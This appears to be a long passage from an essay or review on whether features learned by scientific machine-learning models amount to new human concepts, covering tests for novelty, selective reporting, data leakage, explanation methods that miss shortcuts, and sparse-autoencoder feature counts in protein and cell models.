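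### Six tests and their weaknesses

*Learning Physics from the Machines* (Neubauer, 2026), a university course text in note form, lists checks for deciding whether a model has taught people something new. A candidate concept should replace many inputs with something simpler, keep most of the model's accuracy, work on data unlike the data that produced it, and lead to a new measurement or experiment. Together with checks other researchers have used, these suggest six tests.

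The feature should still predict well on data from a different source. This test exposed many of the shortcuts that models learned from chest X-rays, but it cannot expose a shortcut that works at every hospital.

The feature should also improve on the best prediction that people can make with concepts they already have:

Δ = *A*(*K* + *z*) − *A*(*K*)

Here *A* is a measure of performance on new data, such as the AUROC, *K* is the best model built from known concepts, and *z* is the candidate feature. If Δ is close to zero, the feature adds almost nothing to what the known concepts already provide. Champion describes a version of this test that Ludwig and Mullainathan ran on judges' decisions. The network's predictions fitted the decisions better than all the visual traits from earlier research did, and adding those traits hardly changed the weight on the network's predictions. But the extra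 signal included grooming, a familiar concept missing from the list of traits. A positive Δ therefore shows that *K* is missing something predictive, which people may or may not already have a concept for.

A third test is whether a short definition in existing terms picks out the feature. The definition must be short because a correct description can still be too long to use, as in Hewitt and colleagues' example of talking about houses without the word "house". The result depends on how long a definition we allow and whose terms we count as existing.

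People should be able to learn the feature and recognise it in new cases, as the volunteers did with male and female retinas. But people can also learn artifacts. Anyone could learn in a minute to spot the inverted colours in Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays.

A concept should also be useful for a second task. *Is Biology Necessary to Advance Biology?* (Van Stan, Bach and colleagues, 2026, preprint under review) gives the example of "trophic cascade". Ecologists could already describe wolves hunting elk and elk eating willows, but they had no term for how removing a top predator can change the vegetation and even the course of a river. Once they had the term, they could measure the strength of a cascade and look for cascades elsewhere. But a second use may take decades to appear, and some artifacts would also pass this test. For example, a chest drain probably helps to predict both a collapsed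 lung and a long hospital stay.

The last test is to change the feature in the world and see whether the outcome changes. Oh and Jin list such interventions as one kind of outside evidence that can support a claim about how a phenomenon works. But many good concepts would fail this test because they describe signs instead of causes. Moving a barometer's needle, for example, doesn't change the weather. The test also can't be applied to concepts like prime numbers, which nobody can change.

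Changing the data source and intervening can test whether the feature belongs to the phenomenon. The difference in performance and the search for a short definition help show whether the feature is new. Whether it can be learned and put to a second use helps show whether it works as a concept.

### How vocabulary and length decide what is new

Suppose we count a feature as new if no definition of at most *L* words, using only the vocabulary *V*, picks it out accurately. Whether a feature counts as new can then change if we change *L*, *V* or the accuracy we require.

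The length of a description matters because, with enough words, people can express any division of the cases they have seen. There are 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, ways to sort 200 image patches into two groups. A vocabulary of 1,000 words yields 10⁶³ strings of 21 words, so a codebook could give every sorting its own string. But no one could use that codebook to decide where to put a 201st patch.

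The same arithmetic shows that the test is easy to pass when the word limit is strict. There are only 10¹⁵ strings of five words, so almost every way of sorting the patches lacks a five-word definition. Nearly all of those sortings are random and not worth naming.

Whether a concept counts as new also depends on which field's vocabulary it is compared with. Champion describes a 2017 study in which Krenn and colleagues used a search program to design experiments in quantum optics. They wanted to entangle more than two photons with one another in many dimensions, and let the program use only two crystals. They believed that each crystal produced pairs of photons with three-dimensional entanglement, so they expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. The program found a design with ten. The extra dimension arose when both crystals fired together and the photons' paths overlapped. The researchers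 turned this into a general concept, "entanglement by path identity", and used it in other experiments. But physicists in other areas, such as quantum spectroscopy, already knew the underlying technique.

Even when people have all the ingredients, they may not have the combination. Neubauer simulates particle collisions in which some events contain a heavy particle. The particle's energy and the three components of its momentum each score an AUROC of 0.54 or less at identifying those events. The mass, which a physicist can calculate from the same four numbers, scores 0.912:

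*m*² = *E*² − *p*ₓ² − *p*ᵧ² − *p*_z²

As with the natural slope, a person who knew only the ingredients would have no reason to pick this formula over others.

A short definition can also leave people without understanding. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, imagine that a program discovers this equation for the concentration *c* of a substance in a moving fluid:

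∂*c*/∂*t* + λ₁ ∂*c*/∂*x* − λ₂ ∂²*c*/∂*x*² − λ₃ *c* + λ₄ |∂*c*/∂*x*| *c* = 0

A physicist would recognise the first four terms as change over time, transport by the flow, diffusion and chemical reaction. The last term is just as short, but it corresponds to no known mechanism. Rowan and Doostan compare it to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which were simple and accurate although Kepler did not know why they held. Newton derived them from his theory of gravity about 70 years later. By their definition, a learned model is interpretable only if it can be derived from basic physical principles or if it fills an empirical gap in a model derived that way. A fundamental discovery is therefore not interpretable when it is first made.

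This standard is stricter than translation requires. Astronomers could check Kepler's laws and use them to predict the positions of planets without knowing about gravity. Similarly, number theorists can state the murmurations of elliptic curves exactly but cannot fully explain them.

### Green and grue

A puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows that definitions alone cannot separate good concepts from bad ones. Buckner applies it to neural networks in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020). Goodman invented the word "grue", which means green before some future time *t* or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect emeralds to be green after *t*, not blue.

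The length of a definition depends on the words we start with, and so does the impression that one concept is basic and another artificial. We therefore shouldn't reject "grue" just because its definition is longer and mentions a time. If people had grown up with "grue" and with "bleen", which means blue before *t* or green after it, they would have to define "green" as grue before *t* and bleen afterwards, and "green" would have the longer definition that mentions a time.

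Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in their habits of classifying and justifying. The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped people to notice features that helped their ancestors survive, which gives some reason to trust those features. He also expected mature sciences to move beyond them. Buckner points out that this leaves room for a science based on features that networks detect and people don't.

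A classifier could easily learn something like "grue". For example, a network trained on X-rays from two hospitals might learn a feature that responds to "cloudy lungs at the first hospital or a metal marker at the second". The definition is short and uses only familiar terms, and the feature predicts pneumonia in all the training data, but it may fail completely at a third hospital. People can find out only by testing it there, just as they can tell green emeralds from grue ones only by looking after time *t*.

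The length of a definition is still useful to an auditor because it indicates how much effort a translation will take. It measures how much a person's vocabulary differs from the network's, but doesn't show which of the two fits the world better.

### Whether machine learning can change background concepts

Philosophers of science disagree about how much novelty to expect from machine learning. In *What Kind of Novelties Can Machine Learning Possibly Generate?*, Ratti (2020) distinguishes three grades of novelty in molecular biology and genomics. In the weakest, a machine learning result suggests adding another model to a family that biologists already accept. In the middle grade, it suggests changing the family itself, for example by revising a mechanism. In the strongest, it changes the background concepts that biologists use to describe phenomena.

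Ratti argues that machine learning cannot reach the strongest grade, for reasons that Champion sets out. Biologists need existing concepts either to label the training examples or, if a program groups unlabelled examples, to interpret the groups. The middle grade is possible in principle, but biologists use existing theory to decide whether an unexpected result is reliable, so in practice they won't accept one that conflicts with it. That leaves the weakest grade, which Ratti does consider valuable because machine learning can help biologists search more systematically through the hypotheses that a theory allows.

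According to Champion's summary, Boge reached a less absolute conclusion in 2022. To understand a mechanism with the help of a deep network, scientists already need concepts for the network's inputs and outputs, and enough background knowledge to connect what the network has learned to the phenomenon. They usually lack that knowledge where there is little theory. A network might still prompt a radical change of concepts, but only if the "right set of geniuses" were there to make the connection.

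Champion finds the same argument behind both positions. According to this argument, designing a model with existing concepts of a phenomenon limits strong novelty, because strong novelty is a change in how people conceptualise the phenomenon and such a model cannot produce much change. She rejects that last claim, because a label may identify a phenomenon without explaining it. For example, a label can record whether a place had an aftershock without explaining how aftershocks depend on the mainshock.

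The cancer study supports her on this point. Its labels were survival times, which didn't describe tissue, yet the result was a category of tissue. A new concept can be built from old ones. Ecologists explain a trophic cascade in terms of predators and plants, but it is still a concept they had lacked. Ratti could object that the pathologists interpreted the category as tumour cells beside fat, but that wouldn't rule out its being new. People can also gain a new concept without revising the ones they used to define it. The tumour fat feature left the background concepts of pathology unchanged, so it doesn't refute Ratti's claim about the strongest grade.

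Champion also rejects the first step, because research can have a large effect without changing any concept. She includes in this category surprising results such as the ten-dimensional design, results that reduce uncertainty about whether an idea is worth pursuing, and results that make people aware of a truth they had never considered. She also includes learning that does not depend on the theory of the phenomenon being studied. In one of her examples, astronomers described galaxies by 49 observable attributes and let a program sort them into ten classes without telling it how to draw the boundaries.

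This broader list is more useful for judging machine learning's value to science than for judging legibility. Champion cites the aftershock network as a case of reduced uncertainty, although its features turned out to be familiar. Even that reduction is doubtful, because the same team had obtained nearly the same score from stress measures a year earlier.

Van Stan and colleagues propose a scale much like Ratti's but are more optimistic about its upper end. They think current AI systems mainly recombine known mechanisms or apply them to new conditions, but can also draft candidates for new kinds. People then have to name a candidate, find a way to measure it and establish where it stops applying. The tumour fat feature fits this account well. Their explanation for the division of labour is less convincing. They argue that people notice missing concepts because their living bodies respond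 to the systems they study, but this doesn't explain how mathematicians noticed the natural slope.

### Combining a concept with others

Some philosophers judge whether a person or an animal has concepts by how it combines representations. Boge draws on Camp, who imagines a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat. The best explanation is that the first dog can combine its representations of particular dogs with those of their roles. Camp adds that a thinker with concepts can use them when what they represent is absent.

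Newen and Bartels give a more specific minimum. To have the concept of red, a creature needs a contrasting colour, such as green, and at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as round and square. It must be able to combine either colour with either shape, while treating red and green as alternatives.

The tumour fat feature passes this test as pathologists use it. They contrast "widespread" with "absent" and combine either one with early or advanced cancer, which let them ask whether the feature matters among tumours of the same stage. Nobody has shown that the network can do the same. Its scores show only that it responds to such patches when it estimates risk. People may therefore have turned the feature into a concept that the model never had.

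The test is too easy to pass to be sufficient alone, because "grue" passes it too. Anyone who has learned the word can contrast it with "bleen" and talk about round or square grue stones. But combining "grue" with other concepts doesn't help people predict or explain anything.

### What a faithful explanation leaves open

Even if people translate a feature perfectly, they may have learned about the model and not about the phenomenon. Oh and Jin represent the situation as a chain:

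*f* ← *h* ← *g*

Here *f* is the process in nature, *h* is the model that approximates it, and *g* is the explanation of the model. Scientists call the model reliable if its predictions match the outcomes of *f*, and the explanation faithful if it correctly describes *h*. Neither check tests whether the model works the way nature does.

Oh and Jin argue that this gap doesn't close as models improve. They imagine a diagnostic model that responds to how patients are positioned, where position matches the diagnosis in every group that researchers can test. A second model that responds to the disease itself would make the same predictions, so testing on these groups couldn't tell the two apart. A single patient who was ill but positioned like a healthy person would distinguish them. Since no such patient occurs naturally, researchers would have to edit an image to add signs of disease without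 changing the position, or find a ward that positions everyone identically.

Their argument also applies to a model that is right about every possible case. Two computer programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, one by adding them in turn and the other by calculating *n*(*n* + 1)/2. They always give the same answer but work differently. Similarly, a model that predicts nature perfectly may work differently from the natural process it predicts, and a faithful explanation of the model would describe how the model works.

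Scientists can build knowledge of causes into a model to make it work as nature does, but Oh and Jin argue that this knowledge then comes from the scientists, not from the model. The model could still work differently from nature below the level of detail that the scientists specified.

The argument seems right, so neither an accurate model nor a convincing translation can replace an experiment. This is less of a problem for an auditor, who mostly wants to know how a particular system works and therefore needs a faithful description of *h*. She needs the link to the world when she wants to rely on a label, for instance to know that a feature called "deception" is active when the system is deceiving someone, not merely when it writes about lying.

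### Artifacts that carry information

A feature that fails to reflect the phenomenon may still be informative. Buckner bases this point on the experiments behind the claim that networks use real patterns people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues altered images too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network mislabel them. They then trained a second network on only the altered images, with the wrong labels. This network reliably labelled ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have contained information that ordinary images also contain. In another experiment, networks trained on images made without such features were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images.

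Wallace objected that the wrong labels came from the first network, which had been trained on correct ones, so the second network could have picked up information from the first network's training. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that only the invisible features could have transmitted that information.

Some researchers regard these features as noise and others as real patterns in the data. Buckner suggests that some may be artifacts, which he defines as systematic patterns created when an instrument interacts with the world. This sense is broader than the one that applies to a hospital's metal markers. An example is the Doppler effect, which makes a train's horn seem to change pitch as it passes. A naive listener would conclude that the horn had changed, but weather forecasters use the effect to measure the speed of an approaching storm.

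Another example comes from mathematics. If you approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot shows where the jump is, but the sum's value there is wrong.

Whether an artifact is misleading therefore depends on what people use it for. The traces that reliably showed which hospital had taken an X-ray were bad evidence of pneumonia, but an auditor could use them to check whether a data set mixes sources. Buckner advises finding out how a pattern arises before discarding or relying on it. This is sensible, but people must first identify the pattern, and researchers have not managed that for the race signal in X-rays.

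### Three cases

The table applies the six tests to three of the features that researchers have translated.

| Test | DNA fragment length | Two-part receptive field | Tumour fat feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts in new data | Probably, in 25 people | Yes, in 14 mice in one study | Yes, at a second hospital |
| Adds to known concepts | Unclear | Probably | Yes, unless tumour–fat contact counts as known |
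| Lacks a short definition | No | No, one sentence is enough | Partly |
| People can learn it | Already known | Researchers can apply it | Yes, from examples |
| Has a second use | Yes, in cancer research | Proposed | Yes, in research |
| Changing it changes the outcome | Untested | Yes | Untested |

Fragment length is a familiar concept in a new role, and it remains unclear how much it adds. Goodfire scored methylation and cell type separately, but calculating Δ requires their combined score. All three features together scored 0.84, so Δ would be 0.24 if methylation and cell type scored 0.60 as a pair, but only 0.09 if they scored 0.75. Even with the pair's actual score, Δ would be very uncertain because the data cover only 25 people.

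The two-part receptive field has the strongest evidence of being part of the phenomenon, because the neurons responded as the rule predicted when researchers changed the images. The neurons responded far more weakly to images based on the older idea of a neuron that tolerates shifts everywhere.

The evidence that the tumour fat feature adds predictive information is a hazard ratio of 1.79 for the widespread grade, after adjustment for stage, age and other known factors. A ratio of this size can still mean only a small gain in AUROC. For example, if a sign is present in 30 percent of survivors and raises the odds of death by a factor of 1.8, it will be present in about 44 percent of those who die, and its AUROC on its own will be only 0.57.

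The definition "tumour touching fat" correctly sorts about 81 percent of the 300 published patches into or out of the model's category. People who had studied examples sorted a different set of patches with at least 87 percent accuracy, which suggests that they learned something the definition omits. It may not matter to patients, though, because those whose tumours had the feature but no direct contact with fat did not have significantly worse survival. If we add direct contact to the known concepts, the evidence for a positive Δ largely disappears.

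All three features count as combinations of familiar concepts if a definition can be a full sentence of specialist terms and only roughly accurate. If the definition is limited to three words, the two-part field counts as new, while the other two features still count as familiar. If the definition must also match the model's category almost exactly, the tumour fat feature counts as new too. People who disagree about how many new concepts the record contains may therefore agree about every experiment and differ only in which definitions they accept.

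## How selective reporting distorts the record

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as a new concept, the published examples would not show how common new concepts are, because researchers don't publish every attempt to translate a feature and the attempts they do publish may not be representative. The second disagreement between the views is over how much this matters. People who expect some features to stay beyond human concepts suspect that most failed translations go unreported, while those who attribute the success of opaque models to shortcuts suspect that some celebrated features are undetected artifacts.

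### The best-known cases by outcome

| Predictor | What researchers found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Aftershock locations | Stress measures, or distance and slip | Familiar |
| Alzheimer's disease from blood DNA | Fragment length | Familiar, possibly an artifact |
| Judges' detention decisions | Grooming and heavy faces | Familiar, with more left unnamed |
| Sex from retinal photographs | Vessel length, branching, a darker ring | Familiar, with more left unnamed |
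| Responses of macaque visual neurons | Edges, curves, textures, colours | Familiar, with more left unnamed |
| Sexual orientation from faces | Style, camera angle or face shape | Familiar, but disputed |
| Responses of mouse visual neurons | Two-part receptive field | New on some definitions |
| Survival in colorectal cancer | Tumour cells beside fat | New on some definitions |
| Signature of a knot | Natural slope | New on some definitions |
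| Rank of an elliptic curve | Murmurations | New on some definitions |
| Pneumonia from chest X-rays | Traces of the hospital | Artifact |
| COVID-19 from chest X-rays | Markers, shoulder position | Artifact |
| Beer and beans from knee X-rays | Probably traces of the clinic and the patient | Artifact |
| Race from chest X-rays | Nothing yet | Unexplained |

Six of the 14 cases (43 percent) ended in familiar concepts, four (29 percent) in features that are new on some definitions, three (21 percent) in artifacts, and one (7 percent) without an explanation. These percentages are not the odds of each outcome for the next feature someone tries to translate.

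One problem is that the totals depend on how cases are counted. Five retinal differences are listed on one line, as are all the cues that revealed the source of the COVID-19 images. The four disputed cases would count as familiar if a definition could be a full sentence of specialist terms. The larger problem is that these cases are well known because someone thought each was worth publishing and others thought it was worth discussing, while nobody has counted the attempts that led nowhere.

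### How reporting rates change the shares

Let *p*ᵢ be the true share of attempts that end in outcome *i*, and let *r*ᵢ be the fraction of those attempts that researchers report. The outcome's share of the published record is then

*s*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*r*ⱼ

The sum runs over all the outcomes. In this invented example, researchers report nearly every new concept but few artifacts and even fewer failures:

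| Outcome | True share | Reporting rate | Reported, per 100 attempts | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | 50% | 10% | 5.0 | 26% |
| Familiar composition | 30% | 30% | 9.0 | 47% |
| New concept | 5% | 90% | 4.5 | 23% |
| Unexplained | 15% | 5% | 0.75 | 4% |

In the published record, new concepts look almost five times as common as they are, and unexplained features nearly disappear. The published shares are also close to those in the 14 real cases. The rates are invented, so this resemblance is not evidence that they are right. But it means the real cases are compatible with a world in which half of all features are artifacts and only one in 20 is a new concept.

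Only the ratios between the reporting rates matter, as a rearranged formula makes clear:

*p*ᵢ / *p*ⱼ = (*s*ᵢ / *s*ⱼ) × (*r*ⱼ / *r*ᵢ)

In the example, the record contains six new concepts for every unexplained feature. But researchers are 18 times as likely to report a new concept as an unexplained feature, so the true ratio is one new concept for every three unexplained features. To correct the record, people would need to know roughly how the two reporting rates compare, but not how many attempts were made.

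Selective reporting can also make artifacts look more common than they are, because exposing a shortcut makes a good paper. Suppose researchers report 60 percent of artifacts and only 10 percent of familiar compositions, while the other two reporting rates stay the same. Artifacts would then make up 78 percent of the record and new concepts 12 percent, although the true shares had not changed. Some of the exposed predictors were never meant to be used. Hill and colleagues meant their knee X-ray study as a warning about shortcuts, so it doesn't show how often ordinary scientific predictors rely on them.

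The direction of the bias is hard to determine for unexplained features. A journal may well be keen to publish a finding that a network can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, partly because nobody knows how it does so. It would probably be less keen to publish a later paper that tests a dozen explanations and confirms none. So the record may include most of the startling unexplained results but few of the failed attempts to explain ordinary ones.

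### Artifacts published as successes

Reviews of whole fields give some idea of how often researchers publish artifacts without recognising them. For *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020; final version 2021), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues looked for every new model that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. Their search covered the first nine months of 2020 and returned 2,212 papers. After screening, 319 remained, and only 61 documented their methods well enough for a detailed review. The reviewers judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

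Reviewers found a high risk of bias in 54 of the 61 papers and could not rule it out in the other seven. Some teams used children as the comparison group, so a network could have scored well by telling children from adults. Forty-seven papers tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen claimed an external test, but one of those models had been trained on the test data.

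These figures show that a field can publish dozens of suspect models as successes. They are not a count of artifacts, because a high risk of bias doesn't prove that a model learned a shortcut. The review also shows how rarely anyone attempts a translation. In 38 of the 61 papers, a deep network had formed the predictors, and the reviewers could not assess them for bias because nobody knew what they were. The table of outcomes leaves out models like these, whatever their features are.

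The selection formula assumes that researchers identify each outcome correctly, which is false when they fail to recognise an artifact. In the invented example, 50 of every 100 attempts involve an artifact. Suppose that researchers recognise 40 of these and report four, but mistake the other ten for new concepts and report nine. The record would then contain 13.5 "new concepts" per 100 attempts, of which nine, or two thirds, would be artifacts.

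Data leakage, which Shah suspected in the aftershock study, is easier to count than bias. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They continued the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, where the latest count, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields.

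The total doesn't give an error rate, but one can be calculated for the 20 of the 41 reviews on the list that state how many papers they examined. Together, they found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55 percent. The rate ranged from 15 percent in one review of brain imaging to 100 percent in two small reviews. A single review of legal research accounted for more than a quarter of the affected papers, and without it the overall rate is 48 percent.

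Even these rates are probably too high for science as a whole, because the list includes only reviews that found problems. They also depend on what counts as a problem. For example, the list records leakage or similar errors in 16 of the papers Roberts and colleagues reviewed, but they judged 54 to be at high risk of bias.

Leakage can distort the record of translations by creating accuracy with no feature behind it. If copies of the same image appear in training and testing, a network can score well by memorising images. Researchers who tried to explain its score would fail, and their failure would look like an unexplained remainder. Kapoor and Narayanan found similar errors in four papers claiming that complex models outperformed logistic regression at predicting civil wars. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better. Princeton University notes that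 nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers.

Corrections also take time. AI Snake Oil describes a cancer study that appeared in *Nature* in 2020 and gathered more than 600 citations before anyone discovered its leakage. Any count will therefore include some results that later turn out to be mistakes.

### Explanations that miss a shortcut or point to the wrong one

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether researchers can catch artifacts by examining what a model relies on. They trained networks to judge the age of bones from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they planted a shortcut by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to every image of one class.

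To confirm that the shortcut had worked, they took images that a network had assigned to other classes, added the tag, stripes or blur, and counted how many moved to the planted class. They classified a network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85 percent moved, and as normal if fewer than 10 percent did. So the researchers knew the right answer before they applied any explanation method, which is rarely true in science.

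Attribution maps usually highlighted the tag when the researchers gave a tagged image to a network that relied on it. But a person who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one, and on those images the maps gave no reliable warning. None of the methods dependably revealed the blur. One method, which measures how sensitive a network is to a concept the user supplies, did poorly even when the researchers supplied blur as the concept. Many real artifacts are more like blur than like a tag. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip fracture detection network that relied on the type of scanner.

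The maps also raised false alarms. The researchers scored how closely each map matched an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical and random images score close to 0. For dog breeds, maps from networks that relied on the tag scored 0.71 to 0.88, while maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.73 to 0.81. Someone who saw only the maps could easily have concluded that a normal network relied on the tag. The same error could make a plausible feature look important when the model hardly uses it.

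Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). Some were warned about possible shortcuts. Without the warning, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with each kind of explanation, so the explanations made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Only people who had both the warning and the method based on supplied concepts rejected it, with a median of 2.

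*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods when the shortcut is unknown, and has a more hopeful subtitle, which says that some of them may be effective. The two papers can both be right, since a method might produce detectably different explanations for sound and faulty models without helping someone who has no sound version of their model to compare it with.

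Checking findings against the literature also favours familiar answers. Oh and Jin point out that a careful researcher would consult the literature on a feature's plausible role before publishing a claim about a mechanism, rather than rely on an explanation alone. This is good practice because it removes many artifacts, but it also makes features with no plausible role in the literature harder to defend, so some real but unfamiliar ones may stay unpublished.

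### Counting every feature in a model

Researchers can avoid selecting cases by counting all the features that a method finds in a model, whether or not they make a good story. Sparse autoencoders make this possible because they produce a complete list of the features they find, called a dictionary. Lad and colleagues did something comparable for recorded neurons, but left out those that their digital twin predicted poorly.

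Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, did this for a small version of ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. They split each of its six layers into 10,240 features and compared them with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a protein database that experts have annotated. A feature matched a concept if its F1 score exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P*, the precision, is the share of a feature's activity that falls within the concept, and *R*, the recall, is the share of the concept's examples that the feature detects. In the best layer, 2,548 features, or about 25 percent, matched a concept. Across all layers, fewer than 20 percent of features could be labelled using Swiss-Prot. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and repeated the analysis, they found features for individual amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, but none for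 more complex biological concepts. The matches therefore reflect something the model had learned.

The result depends heavily on how Simon and Zou counted recall. One feature responds to just two positions in a type of protein region hundreds of amino acids long. Counted by amino acid, its recall is 0.011 and its F1 score about 0.02. Simon and Zou counted a region as detected if the feature responded anywhere in it, which raised both figures to 1. That seems fair, since the feature never responded outside such a region. But the database's label describes the whole region, not what is special about the two positions, so a perfect match can still be an incomplete translation.

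A larger model may have features for more of biologists' concepts. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters had matching features for 233 of 476 concepts, or 49 percent, while the small version had them for only 15 to 20 percent. These percentages measure how many human concepts each model covers, not how many of its features humans can name. The larger model's best dictionary had 20,480 features but only 2,677 matches between a feature and a concept, so at most about 13 percent of its features matched any concept.

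Figures were higher for single-cell models, which are trained on gene activity. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) examined two of them, Geneformer and scGPT. For each feature, he took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether they overlapped with any entry in five databases more than expected by chance. This test found at least one match for 52.4 percent of Geneformer's 82,525 features and 31.0 percent of scGPT's 24,527.

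This standard is looser, because a feature passes if it overlaps with any one of a huge number of entries. The matched features in Geneformer matched almost eight entries each on average, so it is unclear which entry, if any, describes the feature. Kendiukhov checked 50 richly labelled features by switching each one off. For 30 of them, this affected the genes named by the label more than twice as much as other genes. The labels of the other 20 were less accurate descriptions of what the features did.

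He also ran Geneformer on existing data from cells in which experimenters had silenced one gene at a time. Forty-eight of the silenced genes make products that control other genes. The features that responded matched the genes known to be controlled by those products in only three of the 48 cases. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together but little about which gene controls which. A database label can therefore identify the genes involved and still suggest a mechanism that the model doesn't represent.

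In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) showed an immunologist 20 randomly chosen features from scGPT and 20 from a second model, scVI, mixed with single neurons, without revealing which were which. A program also compared the features with known biological processes. For nearly half of the features, neither the immunologist nor the program found an interpretation. This estimate is rough because it rests on 20 features per model and one expert. If the true share were 50 percent, a sample of 20 could easily give anything from about 30 to 70 percent.

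Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025), in *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, used a method related to sparse autoencoders to extract 8,192 features from a model trained on microscope images of cells. They measured a feature's selectivity for a label as the percentage of images with that label in which the feature was active, minus the percentage for other images. At a threshold of 20 percentage points, 455 features were selective for a cell type, 141 for a silenced gene, 39 for a deleted gene or group of genes, and 77 for an experimental batch.

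The matches in the last group are probably artifacts, because batches differ in how researchers ran the experiment. They make up about one in nine matches, the closest figure in these studies to a measured artifact rate. The rate may be higher in other fields, since hospitals lack this laboratory's controlled conditions.

| Model | What counted as a match | Features matched | Features unlabelled |
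|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, small | F1 above 0.5 with a Swiss-Prot concept | Under 20% | Over 80% |
| ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | F1 above 0.5 with a Swiss-Prot concept | At most 13% | At least 87% |
| Geneformer | Top 20 genes overlap with a database entry | 52% | 48% |
| scGPT | Top 20 genes overlap with a database entry | 31% | 69% |
| scGPT and scVI | Expert or program could interpret it | Just over half | Nearly half |
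| Microscopy model | Selectivity of at least 20 points for a label | At most 9% | At least 91% |

Unlabelled features are far more common here than unexplained ones are in the table of famous cases. This supports the suspicion that features people can name are over-represented in the published cases. But an unlabelled feature isn't necessarily beyond human concepts. Donhauser and colleagues compared their features with five kinds of label, none of which describes shape or brightness. Lowering the threshold for a match from 20 points to 10 also raised the number of features selective for a group of related genes from 37 to more than 100.

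Databases have gaps too. Simon and Zou found a feature that responded to a known protein motif, including in one protein where the motif was missing from Swiss-Prot but confirmed by a second database. They also had a language model describe 1,200 randomly chosen features and then predict from the descriptions how strongly other proteins would activate them. The median correlation with the actual activity was 0.72, and the descriptions worked almost as well for features that Swiss-Prot labelled poorly. The test left out features that too few proteins strongly activated, and the language model also had access to the database's notes on each protein. Even so, the result suggests that many unlabelled features represent familiar properties that nobody had entered in the relevant database field.

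Other unlabelled features may be by-products of the autoencoder. Kendiukhov reports that at least 95 percent of Geneformer's unlabelled features tend to be active alongside labelled ones. He concedes that this proves little, because he sorted nearly all the features in each layer into only 6 to 12 groups. Claye and colleagues note that autoencoders trained on different data can produce different features from the same model. The number of unlabelled features may therefore depend partly on the autoencoder used. The Geneformer autoencoders also left 15 to 23 percent of the variation in the model's internal activity unaccounted for.

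These counts weight every feature equally, but an auditor would not. Just nine features accounted for most of the Alzheimer's classifier's performance. A model could have thousands of unlabelled features that hardly affect its output, or a single one that determines it. A more useful figure would be the share of a model's performance that comes from features people have translated, but none of these studies reports it for a whole dictionary.

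### A register of attempted translations

Checklists exist for some of these problems. AI Snake Oil introduced one for research that uses machine learning, and Princeton University offers a template on which researchers explain why their results are free of leakage. These can improve published papers, but they can't reveal attempts that nobody wrote up.

Researchers could fix selective reporting by registering each attempt before it begins, as medical researchers register clinical trials. An entry would name the predictor, give its score on an external test and state how the team will choose which features to study. It would also specify the vocabulary and length allowed for a definition, how much effort the team will spend, and which results would count as each outcome. The team would have to report by a set date, even if it found nothing.

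Such a register would help even if some teams failed to report their results. Suppose that 100 teams register, 80 report, and eight of those have found a new concept. The share of registered teams that found one is then between 8 percent, if none of the missing teams did, and 28 percent, if all of them did. Without the register, nobody would know that 20 teams were missing.

Teams might still register only the predictors that looked promising. To prevent this, the organisers could draw predictors at random from all those published in a given year, and choose features in proportion to their effect on the output. The sample would have to be fairly large, because if 5 percent of 200 independent features were new concepts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8 percent. Features from the same model are not independent, so the study would need many models as well as many features.

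The organisers should also plant shortcuts in some of the predictors, as Adebayo and colleagues did, without telling the teams which ones. The share of these shortcuts that the teams missed would indicate how many of their other discoveries might be artifacts. Some would have to be faint, such as blur, because teams that catch every hospital tag may still miss the traces left by a scanner.

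## Whether narrow predictors are a fair comparison for superhuman AI

Even a complete register of attempted translations would cover only scientific predictors, each built to predict one thing from one kind of data. Alignment researchers worry about systems that outperform people at many tasks and act on what they have learned. The record of translation attempts is evidence about those systems only if they belong in the same reference class as the predictors, and the views differ on whether they do.

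### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which class we choose. A woman who smokes and runs marathons has one risk of heart disease as a smoker and another as a marathon runner. A narrower class fits her better but contains fewer people, and the narrowest contains only her.

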